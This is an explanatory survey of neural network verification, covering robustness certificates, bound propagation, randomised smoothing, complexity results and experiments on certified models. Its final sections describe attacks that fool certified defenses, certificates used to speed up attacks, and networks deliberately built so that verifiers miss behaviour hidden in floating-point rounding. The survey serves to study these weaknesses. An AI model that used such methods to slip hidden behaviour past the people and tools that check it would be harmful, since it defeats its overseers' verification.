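# From local robustness certificates to guarantees about global behaviour

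## What a local robustness certificate is and how it is computed

A local robustness certificate is a proof that a machine-learning model gives the same classification to every input in a stated region around one chosen input. For example, the region might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most two brightness steps in each colour value. Most work in neural network verification, which has developed over roughly the past decade, aims to compute such proofs.

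The models are mostly classifiers, which take a list of numbers and return a class. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the list has 3,072 entries because each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. The network computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest score. It computes these scores through two alternating kinds of layer. Each output of an affine layer is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs plus a constant, with fixed weights. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces a negative number with zero and leaves any other number unchanged, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

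*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's motivation to two research groups that independently found, in the early 2010s, that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can change a classifier's answer. An input changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong is called an adversarial example. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle of attacks and defences in which training against one-step attacks led to multi-step attacks, which led to a new defence, which later attacks also defeated. Unlike testing against known attacks, a certificate covers every change in its region, including changes made by attacks not yet known.

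### The property, stated exactly

A norm measures the size of a change to the input. The max-norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single entry of the input. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation region is the set of changed inputs that a certificate covers, usually all inputs within a radius ε of the original in one of these norms. Image researchers rescale brightness from 0–255 to 0–1, so they write radii as fractions like 8/255.

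The choice of norm greatly affects which changes a radius allows. A max-norm radius of 8/255 lets all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image move by eight brightness steps at once. A Euclidean radius of 36/255, though numerically larger, applies to the image as a whole, so it allows one value to move by 36 steps or all of them by about two thirds of a step.

De Palma and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. A classifier is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε, if

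for all x′: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(x′) = class(x).

In words, the network gives every input x′ within distance ε of x the same class as it gives x. The true class does not appear in the formula. Brau and colleagues point out that if the model is confidently wrong at x, a certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which makes it certifiable at every point but useless.

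The formula is an example of a specification. A specification is the exact statement to be proved, including which inputs it covers and what must be true of their outputs. A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a specification for a given network. It returns a proof, a counterexample (an input in the region that violates the specification), or no conclusion. A verifier is sound if every specification it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the specification.

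### Bound propagation

The region contains infinitely many inputs, so they cannot all be tested individually. Bound propagation instead goes through the network layer by layer and computes the range in which each intermediate value can lie for inputs anywhere in the region.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a network small enough to do this by hand. It has two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

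f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2),

with x1 and x2 both between 0 and 1. The region is the unit square, which is also the set of all points within max-norm distance 0.5 of the centre (0.5, 0.5). To make a classifier out of the single output, add a threshold: outputs below 2.2 mean "low", all others mean "high". At the centre the output is 1, so the class is "low". The specification is that every point of the square gets "low".

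The simplest method computes an interval for each value in the network, layer by layer. The sum x1 + x2 lies in [0, 2] and the difference x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1]. The first ReLU leaves the range of the sum unchanged because the sum is never negative. The second ReLU cuts the range of the difference to [0, 1]. Adding the two ranges gives an output range of [0, 3]. Since 3 is above the threshold, the result is inconclusive.

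The true range is [0, 2]. Where x1 is at least x2, both ReLUs pass their inputs through and the output is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1. Elsewhere the second ReLU gives zero and the output is x1 + x2. Neither expression exceeds 2 on the square. The slack arises at the final addition, where interval arithmetic adds the ReLUs' maximum values, 2 and 1, to get 3. No input produces both maxima, because the first occurs only at x1 = x2 = 1 and the second only at x1 = 1, x2 = 0. Interval arithmetic still adds them because it keeps a separate range for each unit and ignores that both depend on the same inputs.

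Linear bounds keep some of that link. On [−1, 1], the ReLU is at most (z + 1)/2, the straight line joining its two end points. Replacing the second ReLU with this line shows that f is at most (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5, which is at most 2.5 on the square. This halves the error, but the bound is still too loose for a threshold of 2.2. Zonotopes, a family of shapes explained in a later section, also carry dependencies from layer to layer.

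Real classifiers have several outputs, so the verifier bounds the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score among the other classes. If the lower bound on the margin is above zero across the region, the prediction cannot change there, and the input is certified. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) explains that the computed worst case is never better than the real one, so a loose method may fail to certify a robust input but never certifies one that is not robust. Bound propagation is therefore sound but incomplete.

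### Complete verification by splitting on ReLUs

All the slack in the linear bound of 2.5 came from the second ReLU. The first ReLU is stable on the square because its input is never negative, so it is always on. The second is unstable because its input can have either sign. Splitting on it gives two cases.

- Off, where x1 − x2 is negative: the output is x1 + x2, which is at most 2.
- On, where x1 − x2 is zero or more: the output is 2·x1, which is at most 2.

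Both cases stay below 2.2, and together they cover the square, so the specification holds. The second case works only because the verifier adds the formulas before it bounds them, which cancels x2. Bounding each formula separately and then adding the intervals would give 3 again. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is a linear function, and maximizing a linear function under linear constraints is a routine problem.

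A network with n unstable ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ such cases, and listing them all is out of the question for n in the thousands. Complete verifiers therefore use branch and bound, which splits only where it must. De Palma and Urban lay out the loop. The verifier keeps a list of unresolved subproblems, at first just the original one. It takes one, searches it for a counterexample, and stops if it finds one. Otherwise it computes a bound. If the bound settles the matter, that subproblem is done. If not, the verifier picks an undecided ReLU and puts both halves back on the list. An empty list means a proof. (Some verifiers cut up the input region instead, which a later section takes up.)

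In practice, complete verifiers do not always reach an answer. The problem is NP-hard, and every known complete method takes exponential time in the worst case, so every practical tool has a time limit and returns "inconclusive" when it runs out. De Palma and Urban encountered this problem on networks with roughly 230,000 ReLUs while computing explanations, which involves repeatedly using a verifier to check whether particular pixels can change the network's answer. With 60 seconds per query, the standard procedure ran for hours on each image and found no counterexamples.

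### Randomised smoothing

The third method, randomised smoothing, works with any classifier because it uses only the classifier's outputs. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the class with the most votes. This procedure defines a new classifier, the smoothed model, and the certificate applies to the smoothed model rather than the original classifier.

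Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each input value, pA the probability that a noisy copy falls in the winning class, and pB the probability for the runner-up. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, state the certified Euclidean radius as

r = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and its inverse Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Moving the input by a distance d shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. In the worst case, the winner's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). The radius r is the value of d at which these two shares are equal.

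Take σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.326, so r = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. At that distance, each class gets half the vote in the worst case.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a real network, so the procedure estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower bound in the formula (and an upper bound for pB). *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) states formally that the certificate then holds with probability at least 1 − α, where α is a failure rate that the user picks in advance. With α = 0.001, a run over 10,000 test images could produce up to ten false certificates on average. Such a certificate is weaker evidence than one from bound propagation, although the difference is small for many purposes.

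Sampling also makes the method computationally demanding. Suppose σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, and the network assigns all of 1,000 noisy copies to the same class. The lower bound on pA is then about 0.993, and the radius cannot exceed 1.23. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the maximum radius rises to about 1.9. Lin and colleagues report that a tight bound usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 passes through the network per input. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, *RRISE* (2026) puts the compute for 50,000 images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours, with up to 100,000 samples per image.

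A large noise level σ allows large radii but hides detail in the image, so accuracy at small radii drops. Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed model to choose σ for each image, which improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by 17.1% in relative terms. Most classifiers also do badly on noisy images unless they were trained on them. One solution is to run the noisy copy through a denoiser before classifying it, typically a diffusion model (the kind of network behind many image generators).

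### What verifiers can handle now

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, is the best record of the scale at which the first two methods work. The organisers run every verifier on machines of equal cost, and each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, solved 3,164 instances (about 94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

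SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives some idea of what the splitting contributes, because it runs only an attack followed by linear bound propagation. It completed 544 proofs, though part of the gap may come from network types it could not process, since the results list only 17 benchmarks for it.

The 94% needs some care because nearly a third of the instances (1,080) come from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. The competition has 18 instances for VGG16, a much larger image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Some of these perturb a single pixel and others the whole image. The two vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models, are very small. Their designers cut them to two or three layers and three attention heads, about 70,000 parameters in all, and replaced one standard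 component to make verification easier. The perturbation radius for the transformers is 1/255.

A program that implements a sound method can still have bugs. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong result and award 10 for a right one. They counted 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, 58 for another entry, nnenum, and one for α,β-CROWN. They recorded none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which solved 3,108 instances and which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A subtler problem is that many verification algorithms model the network as computing with exact real numbers, while it runs in rounded floating-point arithmetic. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues propose requiring verifiers to output their proofs so that a separate program could check them.

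### Certified accuracy

To compare models, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certificate of a given size. This is a lower bound on the share that is robust. Attacks supply an upper bound, since an input is not robust if an attack has changed its classification. The gap between the bounds can be wide. For one network that classifies handwritten digits, Maleki and Adibi certified 36% of inputs by running two incomplete verifiers in turn; the tighter one alone had certified 22%. The upper bound was 48%, so the status of 12% of inputs is unknown.

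The strongest recent figures without a sampling error come from two kinds of network. For the max-norm, Ladner and colleagues report on networks trained for tight bounds and verified with α,β-CROWN. For the Euclidean norm, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents networks with a known Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. With this limit, a single pass yields a certificate, as a later section explains.

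| Test images | Norm and radius | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | max-norm, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | max-norm, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% | Hu and colleagues |
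| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Euclidean, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Euclidean, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

Neither the max-norm nor the Euclidean certificate implies the other, so their rows cannot be ranked against each other. A corner of the 2/255 box lies at a Euclidean distance of about 111/255 from its centre, just outside the 108/255 ball. The ball also contains images far outside the box, such as those with one value changed by 108/255.

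Certifiability also lowers ordinary accuracy. The ImageNet model for radius 1 has two billion parameters but classifies only 41% of unchanged photographs correctly. The CIFAR-10 results of Hu and colleagues depend on extra synthetic training images, and without them their best figure at 36/255 is 73.2%. In the first row of the table, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 658 of the 10,000 test images with 1,000 seconds for each, so the true share of robust images could be up to 6.58 points higher than the reported 66.04%. That figure means that 6,604 particular photographs each have a proof for their own small box, and the computation covered no image outside those boxes.

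## Theory: what a set of local certificates implies about the whole input space

Certificates of radius ε for n inputs are n separate proofs that together cover the union of the n perturbation regions. They imply nothing about an input outside that union, even one just beyond the edge of a region.

A small construction shows this. Take a ReLU network and an input z outside every certified region, and add to one of the class scores the function

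M · ReLU(1 − s(x)/r),

where s(x) is the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of x and those of z. (The result is still a ReLU network, because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a).) The extra term equals M at z and falls to zero once s(x) reaches r. If r is small enough, the spike misses every certified region, so all n certificates hold for the altered network too. If M is large enough, z gets whichever class received the spike. The certificates therefore fit any class at z.

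Local certificates have one joint consequence, proved in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021): two inputs with certificates of radius ε and different classes lie more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, their midpoint would belong to both certified regions and have two classes at once. A class boundary therefore lies between the two inputs, at least ε from each, but the certificates do not locate it.

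### How much of the space the regions fill

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 grey pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. The input space is therefore a 784-dimensional cube with volume 1. Suppose a verifier certified every training image at max-norm radius 0.1. Each certified region would be a smaller cube with side 0.2 and volume 0.2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸. All 60,000 together would fill less than 10⁻⁵⁴³ of the space, and any overlaps or parts outside the input space would only lower that figure. Even at an unrealistically large radius of 0.4, they would fill less than 10⁻⁷¹.

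The number of boxes needed to cover the input space grows exponentially with its dimension. With boxes of side 0.2, the unit square of the example network needs 25, while the MNIST cube needs 5⁷⁸⁴. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) therefore considers it impractical to cover an image space with finitely many neighbourhoods, especially because verifying each one takes noticeable time.

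Most points in the cube look like television static, and a digit classifier doesn't need to be robust there. The figure 10⁻⁵⁴³ is therefore not the share of digit images that have certificates, but the regions miss most digit images too. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel changes the brightness along its edges by far more than 0.1, so the shifted image usually falls outside the original's region. A new person's handwriting differs by even more. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, think it highly likely that a network in use will meet inputs that are not close to any known one.

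Ideally, a proof would cover all meaningful images and ignore the rest. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen reply that this requires a formal description of the meaningful images, which generally does not exist. They quantify over every input instead, noise included, since the meaningful ones are among them. The price is that a proof may fail because of a counterexample that is only static. (Some researchers substitute a generative model for the missing description, which the section on statistical evidence takes up.)

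### Only a constant classifier is robust everywhere

If no finite list of regions is enough, one might demand robustness at every point:

for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(x) = class(x′).

If a classifier on a cube assigns the same class to any two inputs within ε of each other, it assigns the same class to every input. The straight line between any two inputs a and b at distance D can be divided into N equal steps, with N at least D/ε. Each step has length at most ε, so the class stays the same from one point to the next, and a and b have the same class. For example, an all-black and an all-white image are at max-norm distance 1, so at ε = 0.1 ten steps connect them.

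The example network shows the failing step. With its threshold at 1.5, outputs below 1.5 mean "low" and all others mean "high". Along the bottom edge of the square, from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the output is 2·x1. In steps of 0.1, it goes from 1.4 at (0.7, 0) to 1.6 at (0.8, 0), so the class changes between these two points and neither is robust at radius 0.1. Better training could move the boundary between the classes but not remove it.

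The proof assumes that the walk stays inside the domain. A categorical feature, such as marital status, has no values in between, so the class may change from one category to another. The same walk still applies within each category, so changing only the continuous features can never change the class. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier fairness verifiers that divide the input space along categorical features. Meaningful images might also form separate regions more than ε apart. A useful classifier could then be robust on all of them, but a proof would again require a description of those regions.

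The proof also assumes that each input has exactly one class. In *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2024) constructs an exception, a function with a strip between two classes where both scores are equal and either class counts as correct. He calls such functions very artificial and does not expect ordinary training to produce them.

Any useful global definition of robustness therefore has to exempt some inputs, such as those on which the model abstains or has low confidence, as a later section explains. The exempted share of the cube can be very large. Consider a classifier that calls a 784-pixel image "bright" if its mean brightness is above 0.5. A max-norm change of 0.1 can shift the mean by nearly 0.1, and the mean of a random image is rarely more than 0.03 from 0.5. Almost the whole cube would therefore need an exemption, although MNIST digits would not, because they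 are mostly black.

### Properties that compare two runs

One run of the network is enough to refute a local robustness claim, because the class of the centre x is known in advance and any x′ in the region with a different class is a counterexample. Boetius and Leue point out that a global property has no such fixed reference point. If the network classifies an arbitrary image as a 3, that output alone does not violate the property. A counterexample also requires a second, nearby image with a different class.

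The distinction comes from computer security. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) discusses noninterference, a policy under which the commands of users with high clearance must not affect what users with low clearance observe. A violation is a difference between runs of the system, so no single run can show it. The paper introduced the term k-safety for requirements that k runs together can refute. The main global properties in this field are two-safety properties, the case k = 2.

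| Property | Pairs of inputs to compare | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Global robustness | At most ε apart, with exemptions | Same class |
| Monotonicity | Identical, except that the second has a higher value of the chosen feature | The second output is not lower |
| Individual fairness | Different only in protected attributes, or nearly so | Same decision |

An ordinary verifier can check such a property through self-composition, which places two copies of the network side by side and treats them as one network with twice as many inputs. Boetius and Leue add a small hand-built network before the two copies and another after them. The input network generates exactly the pairs of inputs that the property concerns. For monotonicity, it takes two values of the chosen feature and passes the smaller to the first copy and the larger to the second. The output network returns a number that is zero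 or more exactly when the two outputs satisfy the property.

The second copy squares the worst-case number of combinations of ReLU states, from 2ⁿ to 2²ⁿ. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adds that fewer ReLUs are stable over a large domain than in a small region, so the verifier has to split more often. In the example network, the region of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.2) keeps x1 − x2 between 0.1 and 0.5. Both ReLUs are always on there, so the certificate needs no splitting. For pairs from anywhere in the square, the second ReLU is unstable in both copies, which gives up to four cases.

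Katz and colleagues could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. The gap has persisted. In their 2026 work on zonotopes, Athavale and colleagues report raising the limit for confidence-based global robustness from 15 ReLUs to 500, while local tools handle thousands.

### Worst-case hardness for ReLU networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that neural network verification is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a box of inputs contains one whose output violates a specification made of linear inequalities. NP is the class of problems for which a quick check can confirm a "yes" answer, given the right hint. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a fast method that works on every instance of any of them.

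Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the original proof by Katz and colleagues. That proof used the violating input itself as the hint, without showing that this input has a reasonably short description. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on or off state of each ReLU as the hint, which leaves only a routine linear problem to solve.

The hardness proof encodes 3-SAT as a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy all of them. The network has one input per variable, computes "not" as 1 − x and "or" as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3), and adds up the clause values. An input solves the problem if the sum equals the number of clauses and every entry is exactly 0 or 1. Without the second condition, which the original construction did not fully enforce, setting every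 entry to one half would satisfy every clause.

The problem is still hard for simpler networks. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks with a single hidden layer, one output, and weights that take only three values. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove it in *Iterated Narrow Networks* for networks with four neurons per layer. They also consider a network that repeatedly receives its own output as input, as when a neural controller acts step after step. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

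Wurm proves that verifying local robustness and verifying a global limit on how far the scores can move are both coNP-complete for ReLU networks under the max-norm, so comparing two runs does not put the problem in a harder class. (A problem is in coNP if a "no" answer can be checked quickly, here with a counterexample.) The global problem is harder in practice because the search is larger. The Lipschitz constant offers another route to global guarantees, but *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks.

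### Complexity and undecidability for transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, can in theory read text of any length, so their inputs don't fit in a bounded box that a verifier could search. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given encoder, which reads a whole text and either accepts or rejects it, accepts any text at all. Many verification tasks include this question. For example, to prove that a filter never accepts a forbidden pattern, one must show that no text both contains the pattern and is accepted.

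Sälzer and colleagues prove the question undecidable using a tiling puzzle. The puzzle consists of a set of tiles, with rules about which may lie side by side and which may follow in the next row. No algorithm can determine, for every set of tiles, whether a correct triangular arrangement of any size exists. For each set, they construct a four-layer encoder that accepts exactly the texts that spell out a correct arrangement. Two layers work out the row and column of each tile, the third compares neighbours, and the last collects the results. An algorithm that could always tell whether an encoder accepts at least one text would therefore solve the puzzle.

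The construction needs texts of unlimited length and numbers whose precision grows with that length. Deployed models have a limited context and a fixed number of bits per value, and Sälzer and colleagues show that either limit makes the question decidable. With a length limit, a program could try every text, though a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens. With fixed precision, the encoder can distinguish only finitely many situations, so one could remove parts of a very long accepted text and the encoder would still accept it. The problem is still NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, whereas NP-hardness would do so only if P and NP differ.

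*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves an even higher complexity, EXPSPACE-completeness, for a related model in which attention can be restricted to earlier or later positions. Small transformers of this kind can count to 2^(2^N), which is about 10³⁰⁸ at N = 10, and the shortest text that one accepts can be correspondingly long. The proofs in both papers use hard attention, which puts all weight on the highest-scoring positions. Ordinary models use softmax, which spreads the weight, and Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether their hardness results also hold for softmax.

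### What hardness means for one particular network

These theorems concern families of networks. For one trained network, a specification is either true or false, and the theorems do not determine how long a proof would take. The hard cases in the proofs are networks designed to encode a puzzle, and training need not produce similar networks.

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so there could be as many as 2³⁰⁰ cases to check, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex still proved several properties, including that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Running time varied widely, even within one network. In the robustness experiments, two checks with the same radius and the same permitted change in the scores took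 400 seconds around one input and 38,161 seconds (more than ten hours) around another.

Similarly, the transformer results of Sälzer and colleagues rule out only methods that are automatic, sound and complete for every encoder in the class. A sound but incomplete verifier can still prove properties of a particular encoder. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to the local robustness of encoders used for tasks such as sentiment analysis.

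Because verification is hard in the worst case, success on one network does not guarantee success on the next. This also gives developers a reason to choose networks that are easy to verify, which they can do because the hardness is only worst-case. Making the layers narrower will not make a network easy to verify, so Bournez and colleagues consider restricting its parameters or how its state can evolve from step to step.

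## Experiments on certified models: what the certificates leave out

Some experiments on certified models found that wrong answers can have valid certificates, because the guarantee covers less than a user might assume. Others found that certificates can be false, because the proofs assume the network's arithmetic is exact, while computers round numbers.

### Stable labels and correct labels

A certificate does rule out that some kinds of tampering changed the classification. Suppose a system computes a certificate of radius r for an image it receives. If someone made this image by changing another one by less than r, the original lies inside the certified region, so the model gives both images the same class. The certificate does not rule out a larger change, or an error on the original.

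Cullen and colleagues describe a certificate as a bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, which need not be an adversarial example. If an attacker has already pushed an image well into a wrong class, the procedure certifies that image like any other, and the radius is then a lower bound on the distance to any input that the model assigns to the right class. Their constant classifier, which returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input, has a certified radius of 0.34 at every input when σ = 0.5, although it is right on only 10% of CIFAR-10 images.

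On a benchmark, where the labels are known, one can identify such a model by its certified accuracy, but in operation nobody has the true labels. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable information a user gets is the absence of a certificate. This seems too strong when the attacker is limited, since they also accept that the prediction stays constant if the attacker cannot exceed the certified radius.

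Certificates can also help an attacker, since they identify a region with no adversarial examples, which a search can skip. An earlier paper from the same group, *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), used this information in an attack that found the smallest adversarial changes 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the changes by more than 10%. Cullen and colleagues want developers to show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

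They also consider the objection that partial protection is better than none, and answer that the word "guarantee" may lead users to drop other security measures. They want researchers to study this prediction about users. Users could also overlook that a certificate covers only the network's output. Even a verified network can be part of an unsafe control loop, as the next section describes.

### Natural-looking changes outside the region

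Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed in *Breaking certified defenses* that it is easy to produce wrong answers with large certificates. They searched for changes that are large in norm but smooth and without strong colour shifts, so that the image still looks natural. They also moved each image far inside a wrong class so that its certified radius would be large. In one example, a smoothed ImageNet classifier labelled an altered photo of a black swan as a hook and certified the result.

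A version of the attack that changed all colour channels equally succeeded on 98.5% of the images for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer, and a less restricted version succeeded on all of them. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the altered images had a mean certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for unmodified ones, so the radius could not be used to detect the tampering. On ImageNet at the same noise level, the altered images had smaller radii (0.38 against 0.61), but the search tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes.

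Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks trained for interval bounds at a max-norm radius of 8/255. These networks gave a correct, certified label to 28 to 29% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images and a wrong but certified label to about 33% of the altered images.

Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that these certificates are all true. Each altered image lies outside the region around its original, and the certificate correctly describes the altered image's own neighbourhood. Switching norms would not solve the problem, because a certificate in one norm leaves out changes that are small in another.

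A better reply is to certify a region defined by the changes a system is likely to meet. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) certifies classifiers against learned models of natural changes such as shear, which slants the image. For shear, the verifier certified 76 of 100 correctly classified test images at a change budget of 0.1, but only 4 at a budget of 0.2. Each image had a time limit of 20 minutes, so some of the 96 images not certified at 0.2 may still be robust. This approach covers only small changes of the kinds that someone has thought to model, so an attacker can still choose a different kind.

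### Regions that include another class

A region can also be so large that it includes images of another class. A certificate then guarantees that the model gives the same label even where the correct label has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on MNIST, where certified radii are largest. For 100 random test digits, a program searched for a nearby image that people would read as a different digit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered images, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

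Within a max-norm radius of 0.4, the program succeeded for 37% of the digits and the hand edits for 88%. The team then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at this radius. On the 100 program-made images, the network's predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but the labels that people now gave only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, its predictions matched people's labels 12% of the time. When people read the edited version of a certified digit differently, the certificate guarantees that the network keeps its original class and therefore misclassifies the edited image.

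Networks trained against attacks but not certified had the same weakness. On the program-generated images that had changed people's answers at radius 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, while five robust networks agreed with them between 8% and 27% of the time.

Standard tests don't reveal this problem because MNIST images are nearly black and white. As the previous section explained, two certified inputs of different classes must lie more than 2ε apart, which is 0.8 here. Two different digits almost always differ by more than that in at least one pixel, so the data contain few examples that would count against a radius of 0.4. At a radius of 0.5, every certified region would include the same uniformly grey image.

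Using a smaller region does not fully solve the problem, because no single radius suits every image. The distance to the nearest image of another class varies, and simple norms measure it badly. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always places inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard as classification itself. With such a distance, one could classify any input by its nearest labelled example. They also trained networks on slightly rotated and shifted digits. This brought the networks' answers closer to people's, but the ordinary network's answers were still closer.

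The large MNIST radii are still in use. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of training methods for certified networks, reports a best certified accuracy of 93.95% at radius 0.3. At that radius, the program of Tramèr and colleagues had altered 21% of digits in ways that changed people's answers. If that sample is representative, at least 15% of the test digits have a valid certificate for a region that includes an image of a different digit.

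The problem is less pressing for colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which max-norm changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. Current certificates cover changes of 8/255, about a third of that size, so they seem to avoid the problem, but the finding limits how much larger they can usefully become.

### Proofs over real numbers and rounded arithmetic

The certificates in the experiments above were valid, but rounding can make a certificate false, because floating-point numbers have a fixed number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴ because neighbouring numbers of that size are 2 apart. A computer working from left to right therefore gets 0 for 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ but 1 for 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1. The order in which a computer adds the terms of a long sum depends on the hardware, the software and how many inputs it processes at once.

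Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for false certificates from MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They dimmed certified images until each was only just certifiable, then searched the certified region around it for an input that the real program classified differently. Across 64 images and five implementations of the same network computation, they found such an input in 82 of 320 cases. A fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of them. Because its bounds are loose, CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified none of the dimmed MNIST images and so gave no false certificates for them. Jia and Rinard could still obtain a false certificate from CROWN by designing a network for the purpose.

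An attacker who supplies the network can do much more damage. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built MNIST networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the precision or order of the computer's additions. On the same graphics processor with the same software, one of these networks classified 0.11% of test images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

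They then ran eight verifiers, in ten set-ups, on the first 100 test images. All ten set-ups detected the hidden behaviour in one of the networks that respond to the order of additions, but missed it in another such network and in the network that responds to precision. The undetected order-dependent behaviour never appeared in the eight environments the researchers tried, but it can still occur under other orders of addition, so a sound verifier should have found it.

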